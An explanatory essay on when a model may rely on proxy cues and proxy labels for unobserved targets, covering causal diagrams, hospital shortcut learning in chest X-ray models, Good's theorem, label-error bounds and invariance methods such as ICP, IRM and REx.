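# Which proxies a model is entitled to rely on when the target is never observed

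## What it means for a target never to be observed

A proxy is something observed that stands in for something nobody observes. Lenders treat past repayments as a proxy for creditworthiness, schools treat exam marks as a proxy for understanding, and AI models use proxies whenever someone asks them about a patient's need for care, an applicant's ability or a claim too hard to check. No one can look up the right answer in such cases, so the model has to infer it from things that tend to accompany it, and the people who train and judge the model have to do much the same. Some proxies seem clearly acceptable and others clearly not, but the people who build, study and regulate models disagree about the cases in between.

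The *overseer* is the person or system that gives the model feedback or judges its answers. The *target* is the property a question is about, when neither the model nor the overseer observes it. A *cue* is an observed feature from which the model infers the target. A *proxy label* is an observed quantity that developers put in the target's place when they train or score the model. "Proxy" covers both cues and proxy labels. A poor cue leads the model to a poor guess about the target. Training on a poor proxy label can make the model very good at predicting something other than the target, and its test scores will still be high because developers compute them from the same label.

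In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write the target as $Y^*$ and the proxy label as $Y$. Their examples pair medical need with the cost of care, reoffending with re-arrest, and job performance with a supervisor's reviews. Some people reoffend without getting caught. A sick person who never reaches a doctor costs nothing, so models that predict cost in place of need have perpetuated disparities in access to care.

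### Hidden from whom

Whether something counts as observed depends on who is looking and when. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the model's decision about what to answer. Variables with an arrow straight into that node are observable for the model, and all the others are latent, meaning hidden from it when it makes that decision. The overseer decides what feedback to give, so it has its own observables and latents, which may differ from the model's.

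The main example is a weather reporter. A model receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured sunshine, and the developers have only the same reports.

```
sunshine  →  temperature, rainfall, wind speed  →  model's answer
temperature, rainfall, wind speed, model's answer  →  feedback
```

Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model can make a decent guess about it. But in the second line of the diagram, no arrow runs from sunshine to feedback. For a question about temperature, the developers can write a rule that gives a reward of 1 when the answer matches the thermometer and 0 otherwise. They can't write that rule for sunshine because it is an unobserved target in the strict sense, hidden from both the model and the overseer. The best they can do is reward agreement with their own guess, and Friedl and colleagues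 prove several theorems about where such feedback can lead.

A target that is never observed is hidden from the model as well as its overseer. If the model has a sensor feed or a file that the overseer lacks, it can check the fact directly and doesn't need proxies. Only the overseer then has to judge a report without seeing what it describes. Sharing all the data doesn't always give them the same understanding. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. Neither the operator nor the drone's model can observe the shapes of the surrounding objects directly, but the model may guess them well, while the operator can't interpret the raw laser points.

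Other facts are hidden now but can be observed later with some effort. At first, astronomers could only infer Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted spot and found the planet about one degree from where the calculations had put it. In the diagram, the telescope adds one arrow into Galle's decision. A proxy for such a fact is provisional, because someone can eventually check how well it did.

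### A hospital model with five cues

A group of hospitals might use a model to identify which patients need extra care, such as a weekly call from a nurse. The model's input consists of five cues: the number of chronic illnesses on record, a blood pressure reading, past spending on care, the marker the hospital leaves on its X-rays, and the patient's postcode. Need itself is not in the record. The doctors who check the model's output don't observe it either, though they may have a better sense of it.

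The hospitals could learn part of the answer later by having clinicians examine a sample of patients in depth, or by waiting a year to see who got worse. But as Guerdan and colleagues point out, data include only the outcome of the action someone actually took. A patient who got the weekly calls and stayed well may have needed them badly or not at all. Spending can play two roles in this example. Last year's spending is a cue that goes into the model, while next year's spending is a quantity that developers might choose as the proxy label.

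### How a cue comes to correlate with a target

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) defines the arrow in a causal diagram by intervention. A causes B if forcing A to take different values, with all else held constant, changes how likely B is. Under this definition, a cue and a target can be correlated for several reasons.

| Source of the correlation | Diagram |
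|---|---|
| The cue is a cause of the target | chronic illnesses → need |
| The cue is an effect of the target | need → past spending |
| A confounder causes both | postcode ← income → need |
| Selection into the data | need → admission ← living nearby |
| Chance | no connection |

Chronic illnesses create need, so inferring need from them is reasoning from cause to effect. Inferring need from past spending is reasoning from effect to cause, because need persists from year to year and people who needed care earlier ran up bills (if they could get care at all). Inferring a cause from its effects is legitimate, and most diagnosis works that way. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest testing the direction by asking whether editing the picture would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole doesn't alter the biopsy result, so the disease causes the image, and a model that diagnoses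 melanoma from the image is reasoning from effect to cause.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. Income affects both where people live and how healthy they are, so postcode predicts need even if moving house wouldn't change it. The X-ray marker has a similar structure. Severely ill patients need more care, and doctors refer them to particular hospitals, which leave their marker on the film. The blood pressure reading has a similar structure too. The patient's actual blood pressure drives both the reading and the need, so writing a different number in the record wouldn't change the need. Most people would trust the reading and distrust the marker, so causal structure alone can't explain the difference.

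Selection is the least intuitive way for two variables to become correlated. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, half of them near the hospital, and 10% of each half have high need. The hospital admits everyone with high need. It also admits 20% of the low-need residents who live nearby, but only 4% of those who live far away, since few of them make the trip. Among admitted patients, 36% of those from nearby have high need, compared with 74% of those from far away. Distance and need are unrelated in the town, but they correlate in the hospital's records because both affect who is admitted.

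Two things can also be correlated by chance, with no causal link between them. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list sampling noise among the origins of misleading correlations. Rare conditions are especially exposed to it. When Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, compared two makes of X-ray scanner on collapsed lungs, only 4 of the 82 positive images in their test set came from one of the makes, so few that almost any pattern could appear in them by chance.

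These diagrams also show when a cue has nothing left to add. Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one of them gives no information about the other. For a cue $C$, a target $T$ and a third variable $Z$:

$$P(T \mid C, Z) = P(T \mid Z)$$

Castro and colleagues use the example of sunlight, which damages skin cells and raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but not among people with the same sun exposure, and under this model vitamin supplements would do nothing to the damaged DNA. Similarly, in a chain where sunlight causes cancer only by damaging cells, sunlight gives no further information about cancer once a doctor knows the damage. Looking only at admitted patients, by contrast, creates a dependence that wasn't there before. Because a chain and a common cause produce the same pattern of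 independence, telling them apart requires knowing how the data came about, in addition to the correlations.

In the hospital example, the marker and the patient's need are conditionally independent given the hospital, at least if the marker is the same on every film the hospital takes. A model that reads the marker therefore learns only which hospital the patient is in.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

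The marker comes from a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems and tested whether they still worked elsewhere. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a hospital network in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

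A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only the share of cases that came from each hospital.

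| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the first row is much larger than the uncertainty. I think this is much better evidence than the metal token, the detail people usually remember.

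Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia networks, only to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images, and heatmaps showed it responding to a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Later accounts, including Ye and colleagues', say the pneumonia networks relied on the token. That is plausible, but the heatmaps don't show it because they came from the hospital-identifying network. Even that network didn't need the token. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Location can also be a proxy for pneumonia within a single hospital. A network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error, and the pneumonia rates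 there were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively.

The problem persists in networks developed since 2018, in a more complicated form. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, found that networks trained on whole chest X-rays did better with the lungs blacked out than with only the lungs showing. Some of that may be legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, but the result also held for pneumonia, which is in the lungs. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested NIH-trained networks on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. The networks mostly kept their ability to rank patients. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. But the cut-offs for flagging a condition no longer worked. At Stanford,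 the same network's detection rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation bad

Machine-learning researchers would call the link between marker and pneumonia a *spurious correlation*. In statistics the term means a correlation that isn't causal, but in machine learning it often means any correlation the developers didn't want the model to use. A correlation can easily be spurious in one sense and not the other. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well.

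That example is from *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026), which examines what researchers object to when they call a correlation "spurious". Bell and Wang searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and an open copy. They drew 200 at random and removed the irrelevant and low-quality ones, which left 49. They then added 16 often-cited papers from bibliographies, bringing the total to 65. Each of them coded the 65 independently before they compared results. A second round through the other 513 papers added 222, for a total of 287.

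The review of 287 papers found four grounds for complaint, and many papers gave more than one. A correlation may fail to hold on new data (126 papers), be irrelevant to the task (104), cause harm (80), or be one that a human wouldn't use (53). Only 12 papers relied on causation, the textbook definition. The exact shares depend on the search terms, and the second round applied categories that came from the first, so it was unlikely to overturn them. Still, it is hard to attribute such a low count for causation to coding choices.

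Each of the four grounds is weaker than it sounds. No model can generalise to every possible dataset, and Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely say which ones they mean. Relevance depends on the intended task. In a photograph labelled "tench", for example, the angler holding the fish is irrelevant only because the permitted labels don't include one for him. Human-likeness is an odd requirement for systems that developers hope will outperform humans, and human perception varies between cultures. Harm depends on a view of which outcomes are bad.

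### Reliable cues and entitled models

Harm also provides the clearest cases of a cue that works but still draws objections. Online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so a mention of such a group is a stable sign that a comment may be toxic. A filter that uses this sign will also penalise people who innocently mention their own identity. A cue is *reliable* to the extent that it tracks the target in a given population. A model is *entitled* to use the cue if it may base its answer on it, given the answer's purpose and what the model has reason to believe.

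A cue can be reliable and still be useless for a model's intended purpose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so drains appear in many X-rays of collapsed lungs, probably at every hospital. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. As Zech and colleagues observe, a model that relies on the drain may generalise well but still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

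A model can also be entitled to rely on a proxy that is unreliable. In another version of the weather example, the wind gauge jams and reads "no wind" from then on. Its readings are now worthless, but a model with no sign of the fault has ordinary grounds for trusting them. Once the model learns of the jam, it should rely instead on the other measurements and on how windy the place usually is, because its information has changed even though the gauge's condition has not.

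When the target is hidden, even a cue's reliability is hard to establish. The hospitals have no record of need to check a cue against, so they compare it with a proxy label. If that label is next year's spending, last year's spending will look like an excellent cue, regardless of how well either tracks need.

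## The view that any cue that improves prediction may be used

The most permissive view of entitlement is that a model may use any cue that makes its answers more accurate. On this view it doesn't matter whether the cue causes the target, whether a doctor would look at it or how the correlation arose. The view rests on the *principle of total evidence*, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1950. Anyone who judges how probable something is should take into account all the relevant evidence they have. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, writes this as a formula. If $E$ is everything relevant that someone knows, their probability for a hypothesis $H$ should be

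$$P_{\text{actual}}(H) = P(H \mid E)$$

If a patient's postcode carries some information about need that the other cues don't, a model that receives the postcode and ignores it breaks this rule.

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. In his example, a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given the jockey and many other facts about the race. Both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, so it isn't obvious why a gambler should trust the one based on more facts. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer ten years later in a three-page note, but Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had reached similar arguments decades earlier (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

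### Good's theorem

Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of a decision's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Schurz illustrates the theorem with a hiker in a sunny region who must decide today whether to pack an umbrella for tomorrow, when the chance of rain is 20%. Packing it is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. The expected utility of packing it is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, which is less than 0, so the hiker should leave it at home.

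Now suppose the hiker can check a barometer. The chance of rain is 95% if the reading has fallen and 15% if it hasn't, which implies that the reading falls on 6.25% of days. On those days, packing the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, so the hiker should pack it. On other days, packing it has an expected utility of −0.4, so the hiker should leave it at home. Checking the barometer therefore raises expected utility from 0 to 0.0625 × 2.8 = 0.175.

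The general proof follows the same steps. Someone must choose among acts $A_j$, and each act has utility $u_{ij}$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true. A free observation has possible results $E_k$. A person who doesn't look has to pick one act for all the results, so the most they can expect is

$$\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i, E_k)\, u_{ij}$$

A person who looks can pick the best act for each result separately, and expects

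$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i, E_k)\, u_{ij}$$

Looking can't be worse than not looking, because the person who looks can still choose the same act whatever the result. It is strictly better unless one act is best for every result.

The proof doesn't refer to causes. The hiker is right to consult a barometer even though its fall doesn't bring rain. The theorem also covers a model that only answers questions because, as Schurz points out, a prediction is an act whose utility is its score. Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, but he argued that it also applies to evidence someone already has, since consulting a record is itself an observation. For a model with five cues in its input, that observation takes almost no computation.

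The theorem has conditions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, notes that the observation mustn't change the facts that matter, as it does when someone lights a match to check that it is dry. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the example of a reader who spoils a crime novel by looking up the villain. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that more information can also hurt in strategic settings, where actions change the probabilities of the states. These exceptions matter little to a model that reads a hospital record, although people who learn which cues a model uses may start to manipulate them.

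A more serious condition is that the probabilities must be right. Suppose the barometer breaks, so that rain follows a fall only 20% of the time. A hiker who still believes the 95% figure will pack the umbrella on those days, at an expected utility of −0.2 each time, and do worse than someone who never looks at the barometer. The pneumonia networks had a similar problem in Indiana, where the link they had learned between hospital and disease no longer held. A defender of the predictive view can reply that the networks gave the cue too much weight, and that its weight should have been close to zero at a new hospital. Experiments test how well this approach works in practice by comparing models trained on all features with models trained only on causal ones.

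### Accurate cues with no causal role

Bell and Wang's example of a useful correlation that isn't causal is the link between moonlight and tides. The link is stable because the moon drives both, and nobody expects that to change. According to *Tidal Variations*, a page from the American ocean agency NOAA, tides are largest when the sun, moon and Earth line up, at new moon and full moon, and moderate a week later. The darkest and brightest nights therefore both have large tides, while half-lit nights have moderate ones. A straight line fitted to the data would show almost no relationship, but a model that learned the curve could predict the tides well, at least on clear nights.

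Refusing to use moonlight would only make the predictions worse. If an almanac gave the moon's phase, moonlight could be dropped, but only because its brightness adds nothing to the prediction once the phase is known. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built the dog pictures in *Spawrious* to catch models that rely on the background, but even they accept that non-causal features aren't always harmful, since people use context too.

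The economist Charles Manski has made a similar argument about race, which many doctors want to remove from formulas that estimate the risk of disease. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) describes race as "simply a covariate", meaning one more observed feature that may help to predict illness, and says that such prediction doesn't require causal analysis. Some critics object that race is a social concept and not a biological one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) replies that they haven't explained why a social category would be an inappropriate predictor. Manski's argument also allows that race might become irrelevant to the prediction once a patient's DNA and surroundings are known.

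But a cue that makes predictions more accurate may do little to improve decisions. Good's theorem guarantees a gain only when a cue changes a decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that including race and ethnicity made risk estimates substantially more accurate but brought only modest clinical benefits. The great majority of people got the same screening recommendation either way, and for the rest, it made relatively little difference whether they were screened.

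Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary infection in feverish children under two. An early version used race. A later one replaced it with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. The switch changed the recommendation about inserting a catheter for 77 of 292 children, but average expected utility fell only from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the later version also added two cues, and some of the probabilities in the calculation come from the calculators themselves. It does suggest that removing a predictive cue can leave expected utility almost unchanged when other cues can replace it.

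### Accuracy against a proxy label

A tide gauge or a urine culture eventually shows how good a prediction was. When nobody observes the target, developers can check only whether a cue improves prediction of the proxy label. Good's theorem still holds, but the utility it applies to is now success at predicting the label, and a cue that improves those predictions can make answers about the target worse.

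Suppose 40 of 100 patients have high need, but only 24 of those 40 can easily get to a doctor. Those 24 run up large bills and the other 76 patients don't. Developers train a model to predict large bills from a record of illness that happens to reveal need perfectly. The model flags all 40 high-need patients, since 60% of them have large bills. This identifies everyone with high need but gets 16 patients' bills wrong. The developers then add postcode, which happens to reveal exactly who can easily get to a doctor, and the model flags only the 24. The developers see its accuracy on bills rise from 84% to 100%, but because they never observe need, they don't see its accuracy on need fall from 100% to 84%.

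### How far a label can mislead

If developers know roughly how often a label is wrong, they can put limits on how wrong the model is. Let $T$ be the target, $Y$ the label and $M$ the model's answer. If the model agrees with the label and the label is correct, the model is correct too. So whenever the model is wrong about the target, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong (or both):

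$$P(M \neq T) \le P(M \neq Y) + P(Y \neq T)$$

By the same reasoning, whenever the model disagrees with the label, at least one of them is wrong about the target, so $P(M \neq Y) \le P(M \neq T) + P(Y \neq T)$. Putting the two inequalities together gives

$$\left| P(M \neq T) - P(M \neq Y) \right| \le P(Y \neq T)$$

The model's true error rate differs from its rate of disagreement with the label by at most the label's own error rate. The true error rate is also at least the label's error rate minus the rate of disagreement, because when the label is wrong, the model either disagrees with it or repeats the mistake.

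In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a yes-or-no label is wrong for 200. Model A disagrees with the label on 50 patients and Model B on 150.

| Model | Disagreement with label | True error if every disagreement corrects the label | True error if every disagreement is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| B | 15% | 5% | 35% |

Judged by the label, A makes a third as many errors as B. But the true error counts could be 250 patients for A and 50 for B, or 150 for A and 350 for B. They depend on whether the models disagree with the label on patients it got right or on patients it got wrong, and we can't tell that from the label.

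One reply is that random label errors do little harm to comparisons between models. If the label had a 20% chance of being wrong for every patient, regardless of the model's answer, a model with true error rate $r$ would disagree with the label at a rate of $0.2 + 0.6r$. Better models would then get better scores, given enough data. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves similar results and concludes that a small set of noisy labels is reliable enough for choosing between models. In its example, the measured accuracy is off by no more than 0.048 with 99% probability, but that margin covers only sampling error, not errors in the labels.

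The reply doesn't make the comparison of A and B valid. If the label's errors were random, any model would differ from the label at least 20% of the time in the long run, but A and B both differ from it less often than that. They must have learned to reproduce some of the label's mistakes, which a model can do when the mistakes follow a pattern, as when people who can't get care have low bills. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that the relation between the two error rates depends on how a model's accuracy and the label's error rate vary together from case to case, and notes that the two generally aren't independent.

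In practice, the loss of accuracy ranges from slight to severe. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) reports that when researchers used imperfect labels to choose a model from each of 18 collections, their choice was always less accurate than the best model in the collection, by between 0.96 and 15.93 percentage points. The loss was under two points in four collections and more than five points in five others.

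### Auditing a sample or waiting for the answer

Defenders of the predictive view can point out that many targets are unobserved only because nobody has paid to observe them. Developers can have experts examine a random sample of cases, and this may cost less than expected because the experts need to examine only cases where the models disagree. Models A and B disagree on at most 200 of the 1,000 patients, and on a yes-or-no question exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. If clinicians examined 100 of those patients at random and found that B was right in 70 cases, that would be strong evidence that B is the better model, despite its worse score on the label.

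An audit can also show how often a label errs in each direction, so that developers can correct for the errors. Most developers who use language models to grade other models' answers either treat the grades as the truth or apply rough fixes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the grader's error rates instead. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and passes 72% of a model's answers overall. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, then $0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.72$, so $p$ is 70%. The correction fails if the grader is less reliable on the new answers than on the audited ones.

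Auditing requires someone who can observe the target, or at least estimate it more accurately than the label does. Even clinicians who examine a patient in depth only estimate need. If they are wrong 5% of the time, the same bound applies to their verdicts and leaves up to five percentage points of uncertainty in either direction. Nobody can audit a claim that is too hard for any expert to settle.

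A cue can be tested by waiting if events eventually reveal the answer. Cardholders report fraudulent charges after days or weeks, while some clinical outcomes take years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait a "blind period" and simulates it with about 590,000 transactions. Label-free monitoring caught every change that affected the model's inputs. It missed changes in how the same inputs related to fraud, which no method can detect from the inputs alone. Late answers therefore show how well a cue used to work, and some answers never arrive. A bank, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

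If developers can neither audit nor wait, they have to make assumptions about the label's errors, perhaps using several proxies that err in different ways. They can't test those assumptions by measuring the model's accuracy on the label.

### What the view implies for the five cues

On the predictive view, the hospital model may use all five cues, each with whatever weight makes its estimate of need most accurate. Chronic illnesses, blood pressure and past spending would probably clearly improve the estimate. The X-ray marker might help as long as the model is used in the same hospitals, but it adds nothing if the record already names the hospital. Postcode is useful mainly because the record doesn't include income.

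If the hospitals audit need in a sample of patients, this view is strong, and anyone who wants to exclude a helpful cue has to give a reason other than accuracy. If they have only next year's spending, the view still allows all five cues, but the model may give them the wrong weights. People in a poor district may need more care but spend less on it. A model trained on audited need would then raise their scores because of where they live, while a model trained on spending could lower them.

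## The view that a cue must predict equally well in every environment

On a second view, a model may rely on a cue only if the cue has the same relation to the target in every *environment*, meaning every source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one year. This view would have ruled out the pneumonia networks' reliance on the hospital from the start. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The model is right 88% of the time at the hospital that trained it and 62% of the time at a partner hospital. It learned to use the day of the week because the first hospital's weekend triage concentrated severe cases. The partner has a different policy, and data from the first hospital alone would never have exposed the problem.

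Data from several hospitals might have, but developers usually pool their data and shuffle it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that shuffling destroys the information about which patterns differ between sources. They keep the sources apart and look for features $\Phi(X)$ of the input $X$ that have the same relation to the label $Y$ everywhere. For a yes-or-no label, this means that for any two environments $e$ and $e'$,

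$$P_e(Y \mid \Phi(X)) = P_{e'}(Y \mid \Phi(X))$$

A cue satisfies this condition, called *invariance*, if it implies the same thing about the label in every environment, though it may be more common in some than in others. A model that gives everyone the same score also satisfies it if the label is equally common everywhere, so the condition is useful only alongside a requirement for accuracy.

### Searching for causes by elimination

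Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use invariance to find the causes of a quantity. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), assumes that some set of cues $S^*$ determines the label in the same way in every environment:

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

Here $\varepsilon^e$ is noise that is independent of the cues in $S^*$. The function $g$ and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment, while the cues may have any distribution. The assumption holds if $S^*$ contains all the direct causes of $Y$, no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and the cues in $S^*$, and the environments don't differ in anything that acts on $Y$ directly. A hospital that offered a treatment that reduced its patients' need would violate this assumption.

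The method has three steps:

1. List every subset of the cues. Five cues have 32 subsets, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit one formula that predicts $Y$ from those cues in all the data. Reject the subset if the formula's errors have a different average or spread in different environments.
3. Name as causes only the cues that appear in every surviving subset.

If {illnesses, blood pressure} and {illnesses, spending} were the only sets to pass the test, ICP would select only illnesses, the cue they share. If the test wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time, the true set passes with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it passes, ICP can't select any cue outside it. With data from only one environment, the empty set passes, so ICP selects nothing.

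Peters and colleagues applied invariant causal prediction (ICP) to data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, which ruled out the empty set of predictors. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene was a plausible cause. But ICP is unsuited to images, because each extra cue doubles the number of subsets to test and a single pixel isn't a plausible cause of the target.

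### Learning stable features from raw data

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns the features instead of choosing from a list. A function $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The *risk* $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, where loss measures how bad a prediction is. The objective is

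$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

The sum rewards accuracy across the training environments. The constraint requires that no classifier fitted to a single environment have lower risk there than the shared classifier.

The constraint can exclude a much more accurate predictor. In a simple example, a cause $X_1$ plus noise produces $Y$, and $Y$ plus a little more noise produces an effect $X_2$. The cause and the first noise term each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best weight for predicting $Y$ from the cause alone is 1 in both environments. The best weight on the effect alone is 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other, so the effect fails the constraint. Yet the effect predicts $Y$ far better, with an average squared error just under 1, compared with 10 or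 20 for the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues accept this loss because they want a predictor that still works after any change to the effect, including one that sets $X_2$ to a million.

The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so they train neural networks with a simpler version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

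In this version $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a number fixed at 1 that multiplies it. The second term measures how quickly an environment's risk would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. It is zero when slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not lower the risk in any environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy.

Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compares the risks directly. The version that worked best for them, V-REx, minimises

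$$\beta \operatorname{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e$$

The sum again rewards accuracy, and the variance term penalises a model for doing better in some of the $m$ environments than in others. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The other version, MM-REx, minimises the worst case over weighted combinations of the risks:

$$\max_{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m} \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R_e \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \ \text{and} \ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}$$

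If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0, this is the risk in the worst training environment. Negative values extrapolate beyond the environments in the data. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, a model that errs on 10% of cases in one and 20% in the other gets a score of 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, which would be its error rate in a third environment if the rate rose by another 10 percentage points.

REx is stricter than IRM in that it penalizes differences in risk between environments. If some hospitals' patients are harder to assess, even a perfectly stable cue will give unequal risks, and REx may even them out by making the model worse at the easier hospitals. IRM handles such cases better, but REx has the advantage when the mix of inputs also differs between environments.

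### The coloured digits

Researchers usually test these methods on an example that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that classifies every digit correctly by its shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, and how often the colour matched the label depended on the environment.

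| Environment | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pooled data, so it selects colour, which is right 85% of the time overall. Shape can score better than colour on all three objectives because its match rate is the same in every environment. For MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, colour has an extrapolated error of 30% and shape has 25%. For V-REx applied to error rates, colour has a total error of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while shape has a total error of 0.50 and no variance, so shape scores better once $\beta$ exceeds 80.

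The networks behaved roughly as this arithmetic predicts:

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

These results overstate how well the invariance methods work. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the IRM settings came from a search that used accuracy in the test environment, and Krueger and colleagues reused those settings. In a version of the task that ruled out such tuning, ordinary training, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52%. The example shows that a network can learn to ignore the colour, but someone who doesn't already know what the test environment looks like may not be able to train it to do so.

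Whether the model *should* ignore the colour depends on where people will use it. Suppose a fraction $q$ of future digits come from the reversed environment and the rest resemble the training data. Colour will be right $85 - 75q$ percent of the time, which is better than shape if $q$ is below about 13%. A defender of the predictive view would use colour when $q$ is in that range. The invariance methods guard against the worst environment, which makes sense if nobody can estimate $q$ or if errors in one environment are especially harmful.

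### How many environments are enough

An unstable cue can look stable by coincidence, and such coincidences are easy to find among combinations of unstable cues. Suppose cue A differs between high-need and low-need patients by 2 points at one hospital and 1 point at another, while cue B differs by 1 point at the first and 2 at the second. Neither is stable, but their sum differs by 3 points at both. If the noise is the same at both hospitals, the sum meets the invariance condition, even though both cues might be useless at a third hospital.

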